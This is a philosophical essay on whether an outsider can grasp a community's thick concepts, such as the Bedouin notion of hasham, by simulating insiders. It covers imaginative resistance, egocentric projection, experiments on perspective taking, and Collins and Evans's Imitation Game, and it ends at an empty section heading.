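Heal's principle is a problem for an observer who hopes to acquire a concept by simulating the people who use it. Suppose he wants to predict whether the old woman will think, "She has no *hasham*." If he can think about other people's thoughts only by using his own ability to think about their subject matter, he must already be able to think about *hasham*, which seems to require the concept he hopes to acquire.

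Nichols and Stich deny that an outsider needs an insider's concepts to work out what the insider believes. They imagine Jack, an atheist who knows nothing about Pam's New Age religion. Jack learns that Pam believes a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear", but he cannot say whether she also believes that Sam will lose it. After hearing a few more of her beliefs, including some general ones about when bekongs succeed, he works out that she does, although the sentences are still nonsense to him. Nichols and Stich conclude that Jack needed more information about Pam's beliefs, but not her concepts. In another example, Jack doesn't even understand the logical connectives, but still manages by learning which sentences tend to follow which.

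Jack does well because he has been given the general principles and only has to draw conclusions from them. But suppose Pam comes home from the supermarket and says that the man at the till was losing his Clear. Jack could not have predicted this, because nothing he has learned connects a person's Clear with anything Pam could have seen there. People who use thick concepts make this kind of judgment all the time. To predict such judgments about *hasham* by Jack's method, an observer would need principles that connect the word with veils, visitors and brothers-in-law, so he would again be looking for the complete description that prescriptivists promised. In any case, Nichols and Stich accept that we usually could not understand other people if we could not think about the same things they do, and complain only that nobody has ever denied this.

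A better reply for the observer is that he can start from concepts he already has. In the example of the young brother-in-law, he pretended to depend on a household, to be fond of someone he had brought up, and to care what a visitor would think. He understood all of this before he heard the word *hasham*. Kirchin's anthropologist starts the same way, working outwards from *taboo*.

Concepts close to *hasham* will sometimes lead him to a wrong prediction, and then he needs the insiders to correct him. Suppose he predicts that the woman will cover in front of her brother-in-law when a pedlar's wife is sitting in the tent, but she doesn't. The other women explain that nobody cares what the pedlar's wife thinks. It would be better for him to change what he pretends than to record an exception for pedlars' wives. He had imagined wanting every visitor to respect the household, but the woman wants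 this only from people whose respect is worth having. If he runs the simulation again with this narrower wish, he will get different predictions for a hired shepherd and a visiting judge, even though nobody has mentioned either to him.

After many such corrections, he may no longer have to build the concern from parts. He can then ask directly whether something shows *hasham*, so he has the concept, at least in the disengaged way, and Heal's principle is true of him. This doesn't mean he needed the whole concept at the start.

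He did need to start with an outlook close enough to the community's that he could learn from the corrections. If he were studying Koons's Martians, who flee from actions that have nothing in common that we can see, he would learn from each correction only that he was wrong, not what to pretend instead. And an observer who simulates at home, with nobody to correct him, will keep applying his own concepts while using the community's words for them.

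### Why character cannot be one of the inputs

In *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside* (2009), Heal gives central importance to the rationality that people share, which helps to explain how we can follow another person's reasoning. But equally rational people can react very differently to the same thing. Bailey, in *Empathy, Sensibility, and the Novelist's Imagination*, compares a timid person and a thrill-seeker at a rope bridge. Both look at the gaps between the planks, which terrify the timid person and tempt the thrill-seeker. They differ in sensibility, which Bailey thinks affects both what a person notices and how it strikes them. The timid person also notices shadows and sharp edges that a braver one would miss.

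Adam Smith thought that sympathy could overcome such differences. When he condoled with someone who had lost an only son, he considered what he would suffer if he were really that man, rather than what he himself would suffer if he had a son who died. He changed "persons and characters" with the man as well as circumstances. The observer has to attempt something like this. If he imagines being in the tent but keeps his own temperament, he may predict that the woman will move out.

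Peter Goldie argued that the attempt to simulate another person's outlook fails. *Who needs empathy?* (Coeckelbergh, 2007) reports his argument, which uses the example of Salieri's envy of Mozart. We have all felt envy, but that isn't enough to let us imagine Salieri's, because his was envy of Mozart in particular and grew out of his own memories, habits and character traits. Goldie thought of these as lying below the surface of the mind and shaping what appears there. To imagine the envy correctly, we would have to make our whole mental life as much like Salieri's as we could.

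In "Anti-Empathy" (2011), Goldie added that people normally act from their character without thinking much about it. When a kind woman hears that a friend is ill, she thinks about the friend, and hardly at all about being kind. If I try to simulate her by pretending "I am kind" along with her other beliefs, I end up simulating someone who is thinking about her own kindness, and who may behave quite differently. An observer who starts from "I am a modest woman" will similarly imagine someone who is watching herself be modest, and will probably imagine her covering her face too often.

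Goldie proposed that we stay outside the other person's outlook instead. On his view, we should think of Salieri as another person who sees things differently, much as a theatre audience follows a character who knows less than they do. If we want to help people, we should ask what they want, as we would before buying them a present. But an observer cannot always ask, and cannot predict how insiders will see a new case just from knowing that their outlook is different.

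Coeckelbergh replies that Goldie asks too much of empathy. We only need to shift our perspective briefly while staying aware that we are not the other person, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum calls "two-fold attention". We can do this without acquiring the other person's dispositions. This answers the worry that empathy confuses two people with each other, but it leaves open how we can shift to another person's character even briefly if we cannot do it by pretending to have certain beliefs.

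Elisabeth Camp's account of perspectives fills this gap. In "Perspectives in Imaginative Engagement with Fiction" (2017), she treats a perspective as an open-ended disposition to notice certain things, to use some of them to explain others, and to respond accordingly. Two sisters may agree on every fact about their mother and still have different perspectives on her, because one thinks first of what she gave up for them and the other thinks first of her temper. To try on the other's perspective, a sister has to actually attend to the same facts in a different order and give them different weight, but she does not have to pretend that anything is true. This is like switching between seeing the duck and seeing the rabbit in the well-known drawing. We cannot always switch at will, but someone can help by pointing out a feature such as the rabbit's ears.

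If Camp is right, we can simulate character, contrary to Goldie's conclusion, even though he was right that it cannot be an input. The observer can instead change how he runs the simulation. When he enters a tent, he probably notices the heat, the carpets and the number of children. He can practise noticing first who has the best place to sit, who stopped talking when he came in, and whose sandals are outside. He never has to think "I am modest". He could also listen to the women's oral poetry. According to Abu-Lughod, women in some communities use such poetry to express feelings that would compromise their modesty in ordinary speech. A woman's poem might show him what she notices when she is not being careful.

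This also suggests that he should not build the simulation one state at a time. Roelofs, in *Book Symposium*, observes that when we shift from an onlooker's perspective to a victim's, our perceptions, desires and feelings change together and fit into a characteristic structure, which philosophers who analyse the simulation of single states are liable to overlook. Roelofs is discussing Heidi Maibom's *The Space Between*, in which she distinguishes a person's entire outlook, including character, from another kind of perspective that she finds more useful for understanding empathy. If much of what seems to us like foreign character comes from someone's position, as it does with the onlooker and the victim, then an observer whose prediction fails should first check whether he has imagined the woman's circumstances correctly. The novelist Zadie Smith, whom Bailey discusses, read a novel about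 a salty old white woman from Maine and found that some of the heroine's griefs weighed on her like her own.

Attending to what insiders notice helps an observer simulate their outlook, but it is not enough. Bailey considers Flaubert's description of the ball in *Madame Bovary*, with candlelight on the silver dish covers and powdered sugar that seems whiter than elsewhere. Flaubert makes every reader notice what Emma Bovary notices. A reader with simple tastes but a hidden liking for luxury may be dazzled along with her. But a reader who could only ever find luxury distasteful will picture the same glitter and think it foolish.

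Such a reader cannot easily build the missing response from other experiences. The philosopher Amy Kind has argued that we can imagine much that is new to us by combining familiar parts, for example by working out the taste of an unknown fruit from strawberries and bananas. Bailey doubts that this works when sensibilities conflict. She imagines a gentle person who loves rhythmic gymnastics for its elegance and wants to understand a friend who loves hockey for its violence. The gymnastics fan cannot simply transfer their enthusiasm to hockey, because it is enthusiasm for elegance. Imagining the hockey players stopping now and then to wave a ribbon might help, but it would ruin what the friend loves about the game.

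So the observer can simulate the insiders' perspective only if he already has some way of responding that resembles theirs. Bailey thinks most of us have more of these than we realise. Even a brave woman will hear every creak in the house if a stranger has just threatened her. An observer who generally finds deference contemptible may once have felt it for an old teacher and been glad to show it. If he has never felt anything like it, he can look at the right people in the right order and still see only a woman giving way to a man.

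### What an imagined feeling can do

People who use a thick concept often feel that something is wrong before they can say what. When Abu-Lughod dropped the wrong garment into the washtub, for example, the women gasped before anyone gave a reason. An observer who only imagines the community's concerns can rely on his feelings to notice what is wrong only if imagined feelings arise in the same cases as real ones.

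It is unclear what an imagined feeling is. Sofroni (2025), who treats empathy as imagining another person's situation and responding with a matching emotion, leaves the question open. How the feeling arises matters for the observer. If he decides that the woman would be ashamed and then imagines being ashamed, he only illustrates his own guess, though he may become more confident in it. If he instead imagines the scene and waits to see whether he feels ashamed, he can learn something he had not already assumed.

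Some evidence suggests that people cannot imagine anything they like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions patients with brain damage who do not perceive the left half of what is in front of them, and who also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. Simulation theorists take this as a sign that we visualise with some of the same mechanisms we use to see. If feelings work similarly, an observer who imagines a scene uses his real capacity for embarrassment, which may respond in ways he did not plan.

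The evidence about feelings is weaker. In 2003, Wicker and colleagues showed people films of disgusted faces and later had them inhale foul smells. The left anterior insula, a small region of the brain, was especially active both times. But these people were watching faces, not imagining a scene, and disgust at a smell is very different from embarrassment on a brother-in-law's behalf. Philosophers still disagree about whether we can imagine desires in the way simulation theorists suppose.

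An imagined feeling is usually fainter than a real one, but this may not matter much for sorting cases. In Bailey's example, a gymnastics fan and a hockey fan each see something in their favourite sport as worth admiring, but both may feel light and giddy when they watch it, so nobody could tell from the sensation what either of them admires. Similarly, the observer needs to know what in the scene his discomfort was about. He can find out by changing the scene, for example by imagining that the old woman has fallen asleep before the young man comes in. If the discomfort goes, it probably depended on her seeing the bare face. He can then imagine that she is awake and is the woman's own mother, who also remembers the young man as a child.

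If the feeling comes and goes exactly where the observer expected every time, he should suspect that he is only consulting his expectations. Surprises are the most useful results. Suppose he still feels uncomfortable when the old woman is asleep. He had not considered that the young man, now head of the family, might himself want his sister-in-law to cover her face. The surprise doesn't show that the young man wants this, but it gives the observer a question to ask.

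An imagined scene contains only what the observer has put into it, however closely he attends to it. If somebody had asked Abu-Lughod to imagine helping with the washing, she would probably have imagined a tub of clothes without thinking about whose they were, and nothing would have made her gasp. The observer has the same problem with his own field notes, because he leaves out whatever did not strike him at the time. He will do better if he runs his simulations on scenes he is actually watching, or on stories that insiders have told him. Insiders may mention that the old woman sat down before anyone had asked her to, which he would not have thought worth writing down.

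## How the simulation goes wrong

An observer can carry out every step of a simulation and still be wrong about the woman in the tent. He may leave something out of the scene. He may also balk at imagining the insiders' outlook because he finds their values repugnant, which philosophers call imaginative resistance. Or he may imagine the scene easily because he has filled it with his own values and feelings. This last error is harder to notice because nothing feels wrong to him.

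### Hume and Giselda

Hume described imaginative resistance in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), before it had a name. He thought readers could get used to old poems in which princesses fetch water and kings cook their own dinners. He found it much harder to enjoy a poem that depicts vicious conduct without any sign of blame. He wrote of the feelings readers are supposed to share in such a poem, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments".

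Earlier in the essay, Hume says that the people who invented the word "charity", and used it as praise, taught others to be charitable more effectively than any lawgiver who wrote this down as a rule. Charity is what we now call a thick concept. If Hume is right, someone who learns such a concept from the people who use it also learns what they approve of. This is welcome with charity, but less welcome with a concept people use to praise a man for killing to avenge an insult.

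In Kendall Walton's example, which has become standard in the modern debate, we read in a story that Giselda was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Readers accept that she killed the baby, as they would accept a talking mouse, but they refuse to accept that she was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, they become aware that this is a narrator's opinion and want to answer, "That's what you think."

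### Cannot or will not

Hume said that he could not enter into the poet's feelings and that he ought not to. Later philosophers have mostly tried to explain resistance by an inability or an unwillingness.

Walton suspects that we cannot imagine that Giselda was right. Whether an act is wrong depends on what the act is like, and he thinks we cannot imagine this dependence being different from how we believe it is. Brian Weatherson's *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (2004) extends the idea beyond morality. In one of its examples, Don Quixote's favourite piece of furniture is a television that is just like an ordinary knife. Nobody objects to this on moral grounds, but we still cannot imagine it, because being a television depends on what a thing does, and an author cannot change what a knife does by calling it a television.

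Tamar Gendler argued in 2000 that readers are unwilling to imagine that the view of girls in the story about Giselda is true. She wrote a story in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven, and claimed that we can imagine this by attending to different parts at different times. If we can imagine something impossible, she reasoned, impossibility does not explain why we resist the story about Giselda. She thought readers apply what they read in realistic stories to the actual world. A novel about doctors may teach them the symptoms of a thyroid disease, and they feel that the story about Giselda is meant to teach them its view of girls in the same way. They refuse to imagine it because they do not want to see the actual world like that. Gendler later gave less weight to what readers want.

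Both explanations may be partly right. Emine Hande Tuna distinguishes imagining one part of a story at a time from imagining all of it together consistently. She thinks we are unwilling to do the first with Giselda and unable to do the second. An observer who wants to predict a single verdict may only need to imagine one part at a time.

The remedy depends on whether the observer is unable or unwilling to imagine the community's outlook. If he cannot imagine that something is right, he may be missing a fact. Kathleen Stock suggests that we could make sense of the claim about Giselda if we learned that every girl in her town who lives is forced into unspeakable slavery. Critics reply that this changes the story, which gives the baby's sex as the only reason. That is a fair objection for a one-sentence story, but an observer can always find out more about a community. If he understands the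 insiders' reasons well enough to explain them to a friend but still cannot bring himself to imagine caring about them, he is probably unwilling, in which case more facts won't help. It may help him to remember that he isn't being asked to adopt these values.

### Experiments with stories

Some philosophers suspected that imaginative resistance was caused only by the artificial examples other philosophers had written. *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance* (Liao, Strohminger and Sripada, 2014) reports two short studies that tested this.

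In the first study, students at the University of Michigan read a story in the style of a Greek myth. Hippolytos tricks Larisa into eating a mint leaf that binds her to him forever, and Zeus declares this just. Students who disagreed more strongly with Zeus found it harder to imagine that the trick was acceptable (a correlation of 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match). They were also less willing to accept that it was right in the world of the story (0.50). A group of 33 students also said how familiar they were with Greek mythology. Those who knew it better found the trick easier to imagine as acceptable (0.54) and easier to accept as right in the story (0.52).

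These correlations don't show that knowing the genre reduces resistance, since people who read myths may be more easygoing about stories in general. So in the second study, the same 30 people each read two versions of one plot, in which a religious leader announces that the youngest girl must be sacrificed to bring back the light, and a mother reluctantly hands over her newborn daughter. One version was a police procedural set in Texas in 2010, and the other was an Aztec creation myth. Readers rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, the statement that the mother did the right thing in the world of the story. The average was 3.03 for the Texan mother and 4.17 for the Aztec mother. They also rated whether each mother believed she had done the right thing, and those averages were 5.60 and 5.93, a difference small enough to be chance.

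Thirty people is a small sample. Readers of the myth had mostly stopped rejecting the claim rather than come to accept it, since 4.17 is barely above the middle of the scale. The versions also differed in time and place, although Liao and colleagues reply that a story's setting helps determine its genre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a later replication by Phelan.

Some people hardly feel the resistance. A blog post, *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, reports that people who hear about Giselda give answers ranging from "I can imagine anything" to not even wanting to think about it. Jennifer Barnes and Jessica Black also found that people differ greatly in how they react to different kinds of deviant claim, and researchers have since looked for links with disgust, anxiety and psychopathy. Kim, Kneer and Stuart (2019) concluded that resistance depends on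 how weird a claim is, whether or not it is evaluative. If that is right, a patient observer's resistance should fade as the community's outlook becomes familiar. After three months among the Awlad 'Ali, he may no longer find it strange that a woman covers her face before her uncle, even if he disapproves as much as he did on the first day.

The effect of genre also suggests a risky remedy. An observer who thinks of the Awlad 'Ali as characters in an old desert tale will resist their outlook less. But he will also stop expecting them to do things that people in such tales don't do, such as worry about a phone bill or think a custom is silly.

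### Whether the observer must imagine that the verdict is right

Readers who refused to accept that the Texan mother did the right thing easily accepted that she believed she did. Williams's observer only has to say what insiders would say, so he may seem able to avoid all resistance by imagining that the insiders find the verdict right.

Imagining that a community finds its own verdict right works only if the outsider already knows the verdict. The readers knew that everyone in the story believed the preacher's every word, so they hardly had to work out what the mother thought. Suppose we now learn that another woman had hidden a younger girl in her cellar. We don't yet know whether the neighbours would call her wicked or pity her. To find out, we have to imagine the darkness, and that only the youngest girl's death will end it. In the same way, an atheist who wants to understand blasphemy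 should imagine that God is listening.

It is easier to imagine fearing that the light will never come back than to imagine that sacrificing a child is right. Anyone can feel that fear, including people who would never harm a child. An observer who struggles to imagine agreeing with a repugnant verdict can often begin with the concern behind it, which may not be repugnant.

Some concerns are repugnant, such as the tribal pride that people express by calling others "plonk". Elisabeth Camp thinks that in such cases we resist taking on a perspective, and that this resistance is not always voluntary. An observer who can't take on the tribe's pride may still suppose, for the sake of argument, that outsiders count for no more than animals, and work out what follows. Richard Moran calls this hypothetical imagination and contrasts it with dramatic imagination, which involves trying on the perspective.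 Using hypothetical imagination, the observer may be able to predict that the tribe won't share food with someone they call plonk, but will find it harder to predict how they will treat that person if he or she has just saved the chief's daughter from drowning.

Thick concepts can also cause resistance that has little to do with repugnance. Todd (2009), in *Imaginability, morality, and fictional truth*, argues that how easily we can imagine a claim depends partly on how thick its concepts are. If a story described a man who slapped every crying baby in the hospital as courageous, we would balk because we know what "courageous" means. An observer who translates *hasham* as "modesty" risks the same problem. When he hears women he has described as modest telling coarse jokes among themselves, he may resist only because the jokes do not fit his translation. He can avoid this by keeping the Arabic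 word in his notes.

Resistance also doesn't always mean that the observer disagrees. In *Imaginative Resistance Without Conflict*, Anna Mahtani discusses a story in which Lucy does something morally ambiguous and the author declares it right. Readers resist this even if they have no view of their own. Similarly, an observer may balk when insiders treat as obvious a case that seems finely balanced to him. He has probably missed something that matters to them, and it is worth asking what.

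One sign of resistance is that the observer starts adding "they think" to every sentence in his notes. Another is that he always imagines the woman acting from fear, which he finds easier to believe than her own reason. He imagines that she covers her face because someone will hit her if she doesn't, and never because she wants to support her brother-in-law in front of a visitor.

Bradford Skow's work suggests another remedy. He argues that readers resist a story's moral judgment only if they are thinking about whether it is correct. When he first read *My Side of the Mountain*, a novel about a boy who runs away to live in a hollow tree, he did not object to the father, who finds the boy months later and cheerfully goes home without him. The observer could therefore listen to a long story about a quarrel over sheep, in which everyone takes honour for granted, and wait until afterwards to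 consider whether he agrees with them.

An observer should also ask why he resists some parts of an outlook more than others. Adriana Clavel-Vazquez argues that sexist expectations about how women should behave lead audiences to side more readily with deeply immoral heroes, such as Walter White in *Breaking Bad*, than with similar heroines. An observer may likewise find it easy to imagine an Awlad 'Ali man's pride in his independence and hard to imagine a woman's pride in her deference, though both belong to the same code. The man's pride may be easier to imagine only because the observer has often seen that kind of pride in films.

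### When the observer's own feelings leak in

An observer who feels no resistance may be imagining the insiders' outlook correctly, or he may be attributing his own thoughts and feelings to them, a tendency psychologists call egocentric projection.

Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym to think about hikers who were lost without food or water. People who had just exercised were more likely than people about to exercise to say that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. Van Boven and Loewenstein think we predict other people's feelings by first imagining how we would feel in their situation, then adjusting for how they differ from us. We often go wrong at the first step, because it is hard to imagine a strong feeling we are not having now. An observer who imagines a community's outlook from his desk, with a salary and a return ticket, will probably underestimate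 how strongly someone there feels the need for a brother-in-law's goodwill.

Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, found that people projected thirst more when they had been made thirsty and had not yet had a drink. They also investigated how similar people felt to the person they were judging. Bownds (2012), in *we dont project our visceral states*, reports that people standing outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and that people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated others' thirst. Both effects disappeared when they were judging someone with opposing political views.

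This does not mean they understood their political opponents better. A conservative standing in the snow is cold too, and a shivering liberal who ignores her own discomfort is ignoring good evidence of how he feels. An observer who thinks of the insiders as very unlike himself may likewise fail to use his own feelings where they would be a good guide.

Feeling close to the insiders can also mislead an observer. *Taking perspective the next time around* describes an experiment by Savitsky and colleagues in which people followed instructions from someone who could not see everything they could. When told to "pick up the mouse", they could see a computer mouse and a toy mouse, but knew the speaker could see only the computer mouse. They looked at the toy more often when the speaker was a friend than when the speaker was a stranger. An observer who has become fond of his hosts may likewise assume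 that they see things as he does, and so forget to ask what they know.

He can check for the simpler kinds of projection. If he was hot and thirsty when he first imagined the scene, he can imagine it again after dinner and see whether he gets the same answer. He can also write down what he would do in the woman's place before he asks what she would do. If those two answers are always the same, he is probably projecting.

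### Taking another's perspective and asking for it

An observer might hope to overcome projection by trying harder to see things as the insiders do. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reported 25 experiments on whether this makes people more accurate. The researchers first described some of the tests to 336 people, and about two thirds expected that it would.

In the first 15 experiments, people looked at photographs of strangers' faces, eyes or postures and said what the person felt, or watched videos of strangers and tried to spot fake smiles and lies. Some were told to take the other person's perspective, and others got no special instructions. Those told to do so reported trying harder to take that perspective, and they took longer to answer. But they were slightly less accurate (*d* = -0.26, where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations).

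The next nine experiments tested whether perspective taking helps when people know something about the other person. Participants judged a romantic partner or a stranger they had just talked to, predicting, for example, which jokes that person would find funny or which activities they would enjoy. Perspective taking did not help here either. Predictions were slightly further from the true answers (*d* = 0.16), though two other measures of accuracy showed no reliable difference. Across all 25 experiments, perspective taking reduced accuracy (*d* = -0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, about 59 in 100 people without the instruction would do better than the average person who received it.

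Perspective taking reduced egocentrism in one test. In the test, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside, and her sister moves it to a red one. People who imagined being Vicki were less likely to think she would look in the red container, where they knew the violin was. But less egocentric predictions aren't necessarily more accurate. In an earlier study of married couples by Stephen Hoch, people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better if they had given their own. Similarly, an observer who sets aside a concern that the insiders share will do worse than if he had kept it.

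The last experiment compared taking a person's perspective with asking the person about it. In 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how much the other would agree with 20 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, and a control group used whatever strategy they liked.

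| What the predictor did | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The difference between 4.9 and 4.0 could be due to chance. But people who had imagined their partner's day also made predictions that were further from the truth on average, and that difference was significant (*d* = 0.68). People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half.

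These experiments show that telling people to put themselves in another person's place, or to do it more, does not help. They do not show that simulation is useless, because people in the control groups also had to think about someone else's mind, and many may have simulated it without being told to. Nobody corrected the participants along the way, the way insiders correct an observer. The comparison with asking was also rather one-sided, since the people who asked had just heard their partners' opinions on the statements they had to predict.

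Eyal and colleagues also used a questionnaire whose statements were designed to be uncorrelated. You cannot tell from your husband's old-fashioned tastes whether he would like to spend a year in Paris. Verdicts about *hasham* should be more closely related, since the same concerns guide them. An observer who asks why a woman covered before one visitor may learn something about whether she will cover before the next.

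*Lifting the curse of knowing* (2021) reports experiments in which people who knew that a message was sarcastic judged whether a less informed reader would notice. They tended to assume that the reader would, but became more accurate after learning how readers had understood such messages. Even a single piece of feedback helped. This is encouraging, but people's own knowledge was bound to mislead them in this task, so they may have learned to rely on it less without learning much about readers.

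*Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases* is closer to the observer's situation, since it studied perspective taking towards American Indians, in a museum and in a laboratory. Perspective taking made participants more emotional and empathetic but did not reduce their harmful biases. The paper suggests that perspective taking can produce accurate judgments when people already know enough about the other group. This is more optimistic than the results of Eyal and colleagues, whose couples had known each other for years and still did not become more accurate by taking each other's perspective.

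### Why a wrong simulation feels like understanding

In the experiment with couples, every group greatly overestimated how many answers it got right. Those who had asked their partners did much better than those who had not, but were hardly more confident. Across the experiments, more confident people were only slightly more accurate, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.14.

An observer's confidence can mislead him in the same way. When he imagines the woman drawing her veil across, he feels uncomfortable beforehand and relieved afterwards, and he can see why, which is also how it feels to understand a friend. But he would feel the same if he had imagined her concerns wrongly, because his own mind supplied both the concerns and the reaction to them. A wrong description of the cases will sooner or later give him an answer that seems absurd, whereas a wrong simulation is more likely to give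 him answers that make sense to him, since they are what he would do if he cared about what he has imagined.

Asking someone how well they take other people's perspectives would not help much. According to *How Well Can We Assess Our Ability to Understand Others’ Feelings?*, many studies measure this ability by asking people about it, which is a poor method if people cannot tell when they are right.

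Living as the insiders do can give him the same false confidence. Eyal and colleagues mention walking around a room blindfolded as a poor simulation of lifelong blindness. A sighted person who tries it may think she has learned what it is like to be blind, but she has learned something about suddenly losing her sight. A person who has always been blind knows where the furniture is. An observer who wears a veil for an afternoon likewise learns how it feels to be newly covered, and may conclude that the women find it stifling.

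An outsider can expect more from attending to what the insiders are responding to. In a study by Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017), people guessed how someone felt about emotional pictures. They were much more accurate when they saw the pictures than when they watched the person's face, though they tended to overestimate how well they could read faces. But seeing the picture works best when people react to it in similar ways. If it shows a woman sitting unveiled beside her father-in-law, an outsider who sees only a family at lunch would do better to watch the face of the insider looking at it.

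### An observer who has only texts

A historian who studies medieval samurai cannot ask them anything. He may read that a retainer killed himself when his lord died, imagine being that loyal, and find the death admirable. If he has imagined the wrong kind of loyalty, no samurai can show him his mistake, as the women at Abu-Lughod's washtub did when they gasped.

The historian can still correct his simulation by reading texts for disagreement. Suppose he finds a letter in which a brother complains that the retainer should have stayed alive to protect the lord's young son. If the historian had not thought of the son, he has learned that his imagined loyalty was too simple. He should revise it, then check whether the new version fits what other writers say about retainers whose lords left no heirs. He would have learned much less from a eulogy that only praises the retainer's loyalty, because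 such praise fits almost any account of what loyalty was.

But the historian won't find an answer in a letter if its writer never considered the question. The brother may not mention what people thought of the retainer's widow, either because they gave her no thought or because everyone already knew. If the historian fills the gap by imagining, he should mark the result as a guess. He should be especially careful if he has imagined a whole household vividly, since he may later remember the widow's shame as something he read.

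### When the imagined values stay behind

Values can also pass the other way, from the simulation into the observer's own outlook. In *Imagining bodily states, like feeling full, can affect our future preferences*, an article for The Psychologist, Young (2017) reports that people who imagined being full then chose smaller portions of food. Eyal and colleagues also cite research in which people who took someone's perspective took on traits from the stereotype of that person's group. The observer may therefore adopt stereotyped traits of the insiders as well as their actual values.

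Asking insiders does not protect against this. In the experiment with couples, the opinions of predictors who had asked about every statement correlated more strongly with their partners' opinions (0.44) than those of the control group did (0.31). Eyal and colleagues think some of these predictors may have moved their own opinions towards what they had just heard.

This makes Gendler's explanation of imaginative resistance seem more plausible. If people sometimes adopt the attitudes they imagine, a reader who refuses to imagine that Giselda was right may be protecting herself from a real risk. Kris Goffin and Stacie Friend argue that resistance can guard us against picking up harmful biases from fiction, but that it can itself be biased and does not always work. An observer who trains himself out of resistance to simulate better may also lose some of this protection.

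Suppose an ethnographer comes home from the field and feels slight disapproval when his niece contradicts her grandfather at dinner. If he thinks it over and decides that old people deserve more deference than he used to give them, he has changed his mind, and there is nothing wrong with that. But if he doesn't notice that the feeling came from the outlook he had been imagining, he may take it for ordinary good manners and expect his readers to share it. To check for this, he could write down his judgments of a dozen family quarrels at home before he leaves for the field, and judge them again when he gets back. Where his judgments have changed, he can ask whether he has a reason for the new ones.

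## How to test the observer against insiders

An observer who feels sure he understands a community's outlook may still be wrong. Trying harder to see things as the insiders do won't show whether he is right, since taking another person's perspective without help doesn't make people more accurate. The insiders have to judge him, and they can do this by seeing whether they notice when he pretends to be one of them. Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed a research method of this kind, called the Imitation Game. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version, the ideological Turing test.

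Both adapt Alan Turing's suggestion that we call a computer intelligent if a judge who questions it and a human cannot tell which is which. Turing started from a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman, or the reverse, and a judge tries to catch the impostor.

### Talking like a physicist

In the mid-1990s Collins began ten years of intense fieldwork among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. After a few years he found that he could discuss technical questions with them, although he had never built any apparatus or done any calculations for the field. He called this ability interactional expertise. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish it from contributory expertise, which belongs to the people who do the work.

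Interactional expertise takes more than following an explanation. In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, about whether physicists had learned enough from a 40-metre prototype to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that the prototype had reduced noise to the required level and that the extra length would provide the remaining improvement. A reader of a clear popular book could follow this argument and would probably think it settled the matter. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running in the "power-recycled" configuration that the big detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, though only of a kind he considered boring to deal with. Collins knew what to ask next, much as Williams's observer has to know how insiders would apply a concept to a new case.

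Collins and Evans explain this ability by separating what a community needs from what one person needs. Nobody would talk about tennis as players do if nobody played it. But once there are players, someone who cannot play may learn to understand the game from long conversations with them. Collins and Evans also conjecture that a person with enough of this expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They call this conjecture bold and accept that it may be false. They suspect, too, that the expertise decays without regular contact with practitioners. This might happen to a woman who no longer believes in chastity and has stopped visiting her parents.

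The comparison with physics is imperfect for thick concepts, because contributory and interactional experts differ in what they can do, while engaged and disengaged users of a concept differ in what they care about. A sociologist who attends Mass every Sunday takes part in the practice but may not believe any of what it teaches.

### The Imitation Game

In the basic game, a judge who belongs to a group sends the same questions to another member and to a pretender. The judge then says which answers came from the pretender, how confident he is, and why. If the pretender has interactional expertise, the judge should find it hard to tell the two apart.

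Collins (2016) reports in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that he took the test himself. A gravitational wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to him and to a fellow physicist. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which, and two thought Collins was the real physicist.

However, the rules of the game excluded mathematical questions, and nobody asked anything personal, such as who had supervised Collins's doctorate. Someone also edited the answers to hide differences in style. Collins and Evans defended their ban on mathematics by saying that physicists do not do mathematics in meetings or when they judge grant proposals. The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* found this so unlikely that he asked an experimental physicist in the field, who said mathematics was central to his work. The result is good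 evidence that Collins could take part competently in a discussion, but weaker evidence that he understood everything the physicists did.

Collins and his colleagues also compared groups. Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, but most sighted people seldom talk with anyone blind, so blind people should be better at passing as sighted than sighted people are at passing as blind. They were, by 86% to 13%. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colours all the time, and Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that judges who talked with them about colour could not tell them from people with normal sight. With perfect pitch, the people who have the ability should be the better pretenders, because it is rare and they live among people who lack it. Collins indicates that these games came out as expected, though he gives no percentages.

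In *Quantifying the Tacit* (2014), Collins and Evans applied the game to sexuality and to relations between men and women. By the same reasoning, gay people should pass as straight more easily than straight people pass as gay, since most gay people grew up hearing straight people talk about love and marriage. But knowing which group is the minority isn't always enough to predict the result. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the project reports that in South Africa white people understood black culture better than black people understood white culture, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Collins suggests that changing power relations may be part of the reason.

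### Pretending to be a Christian

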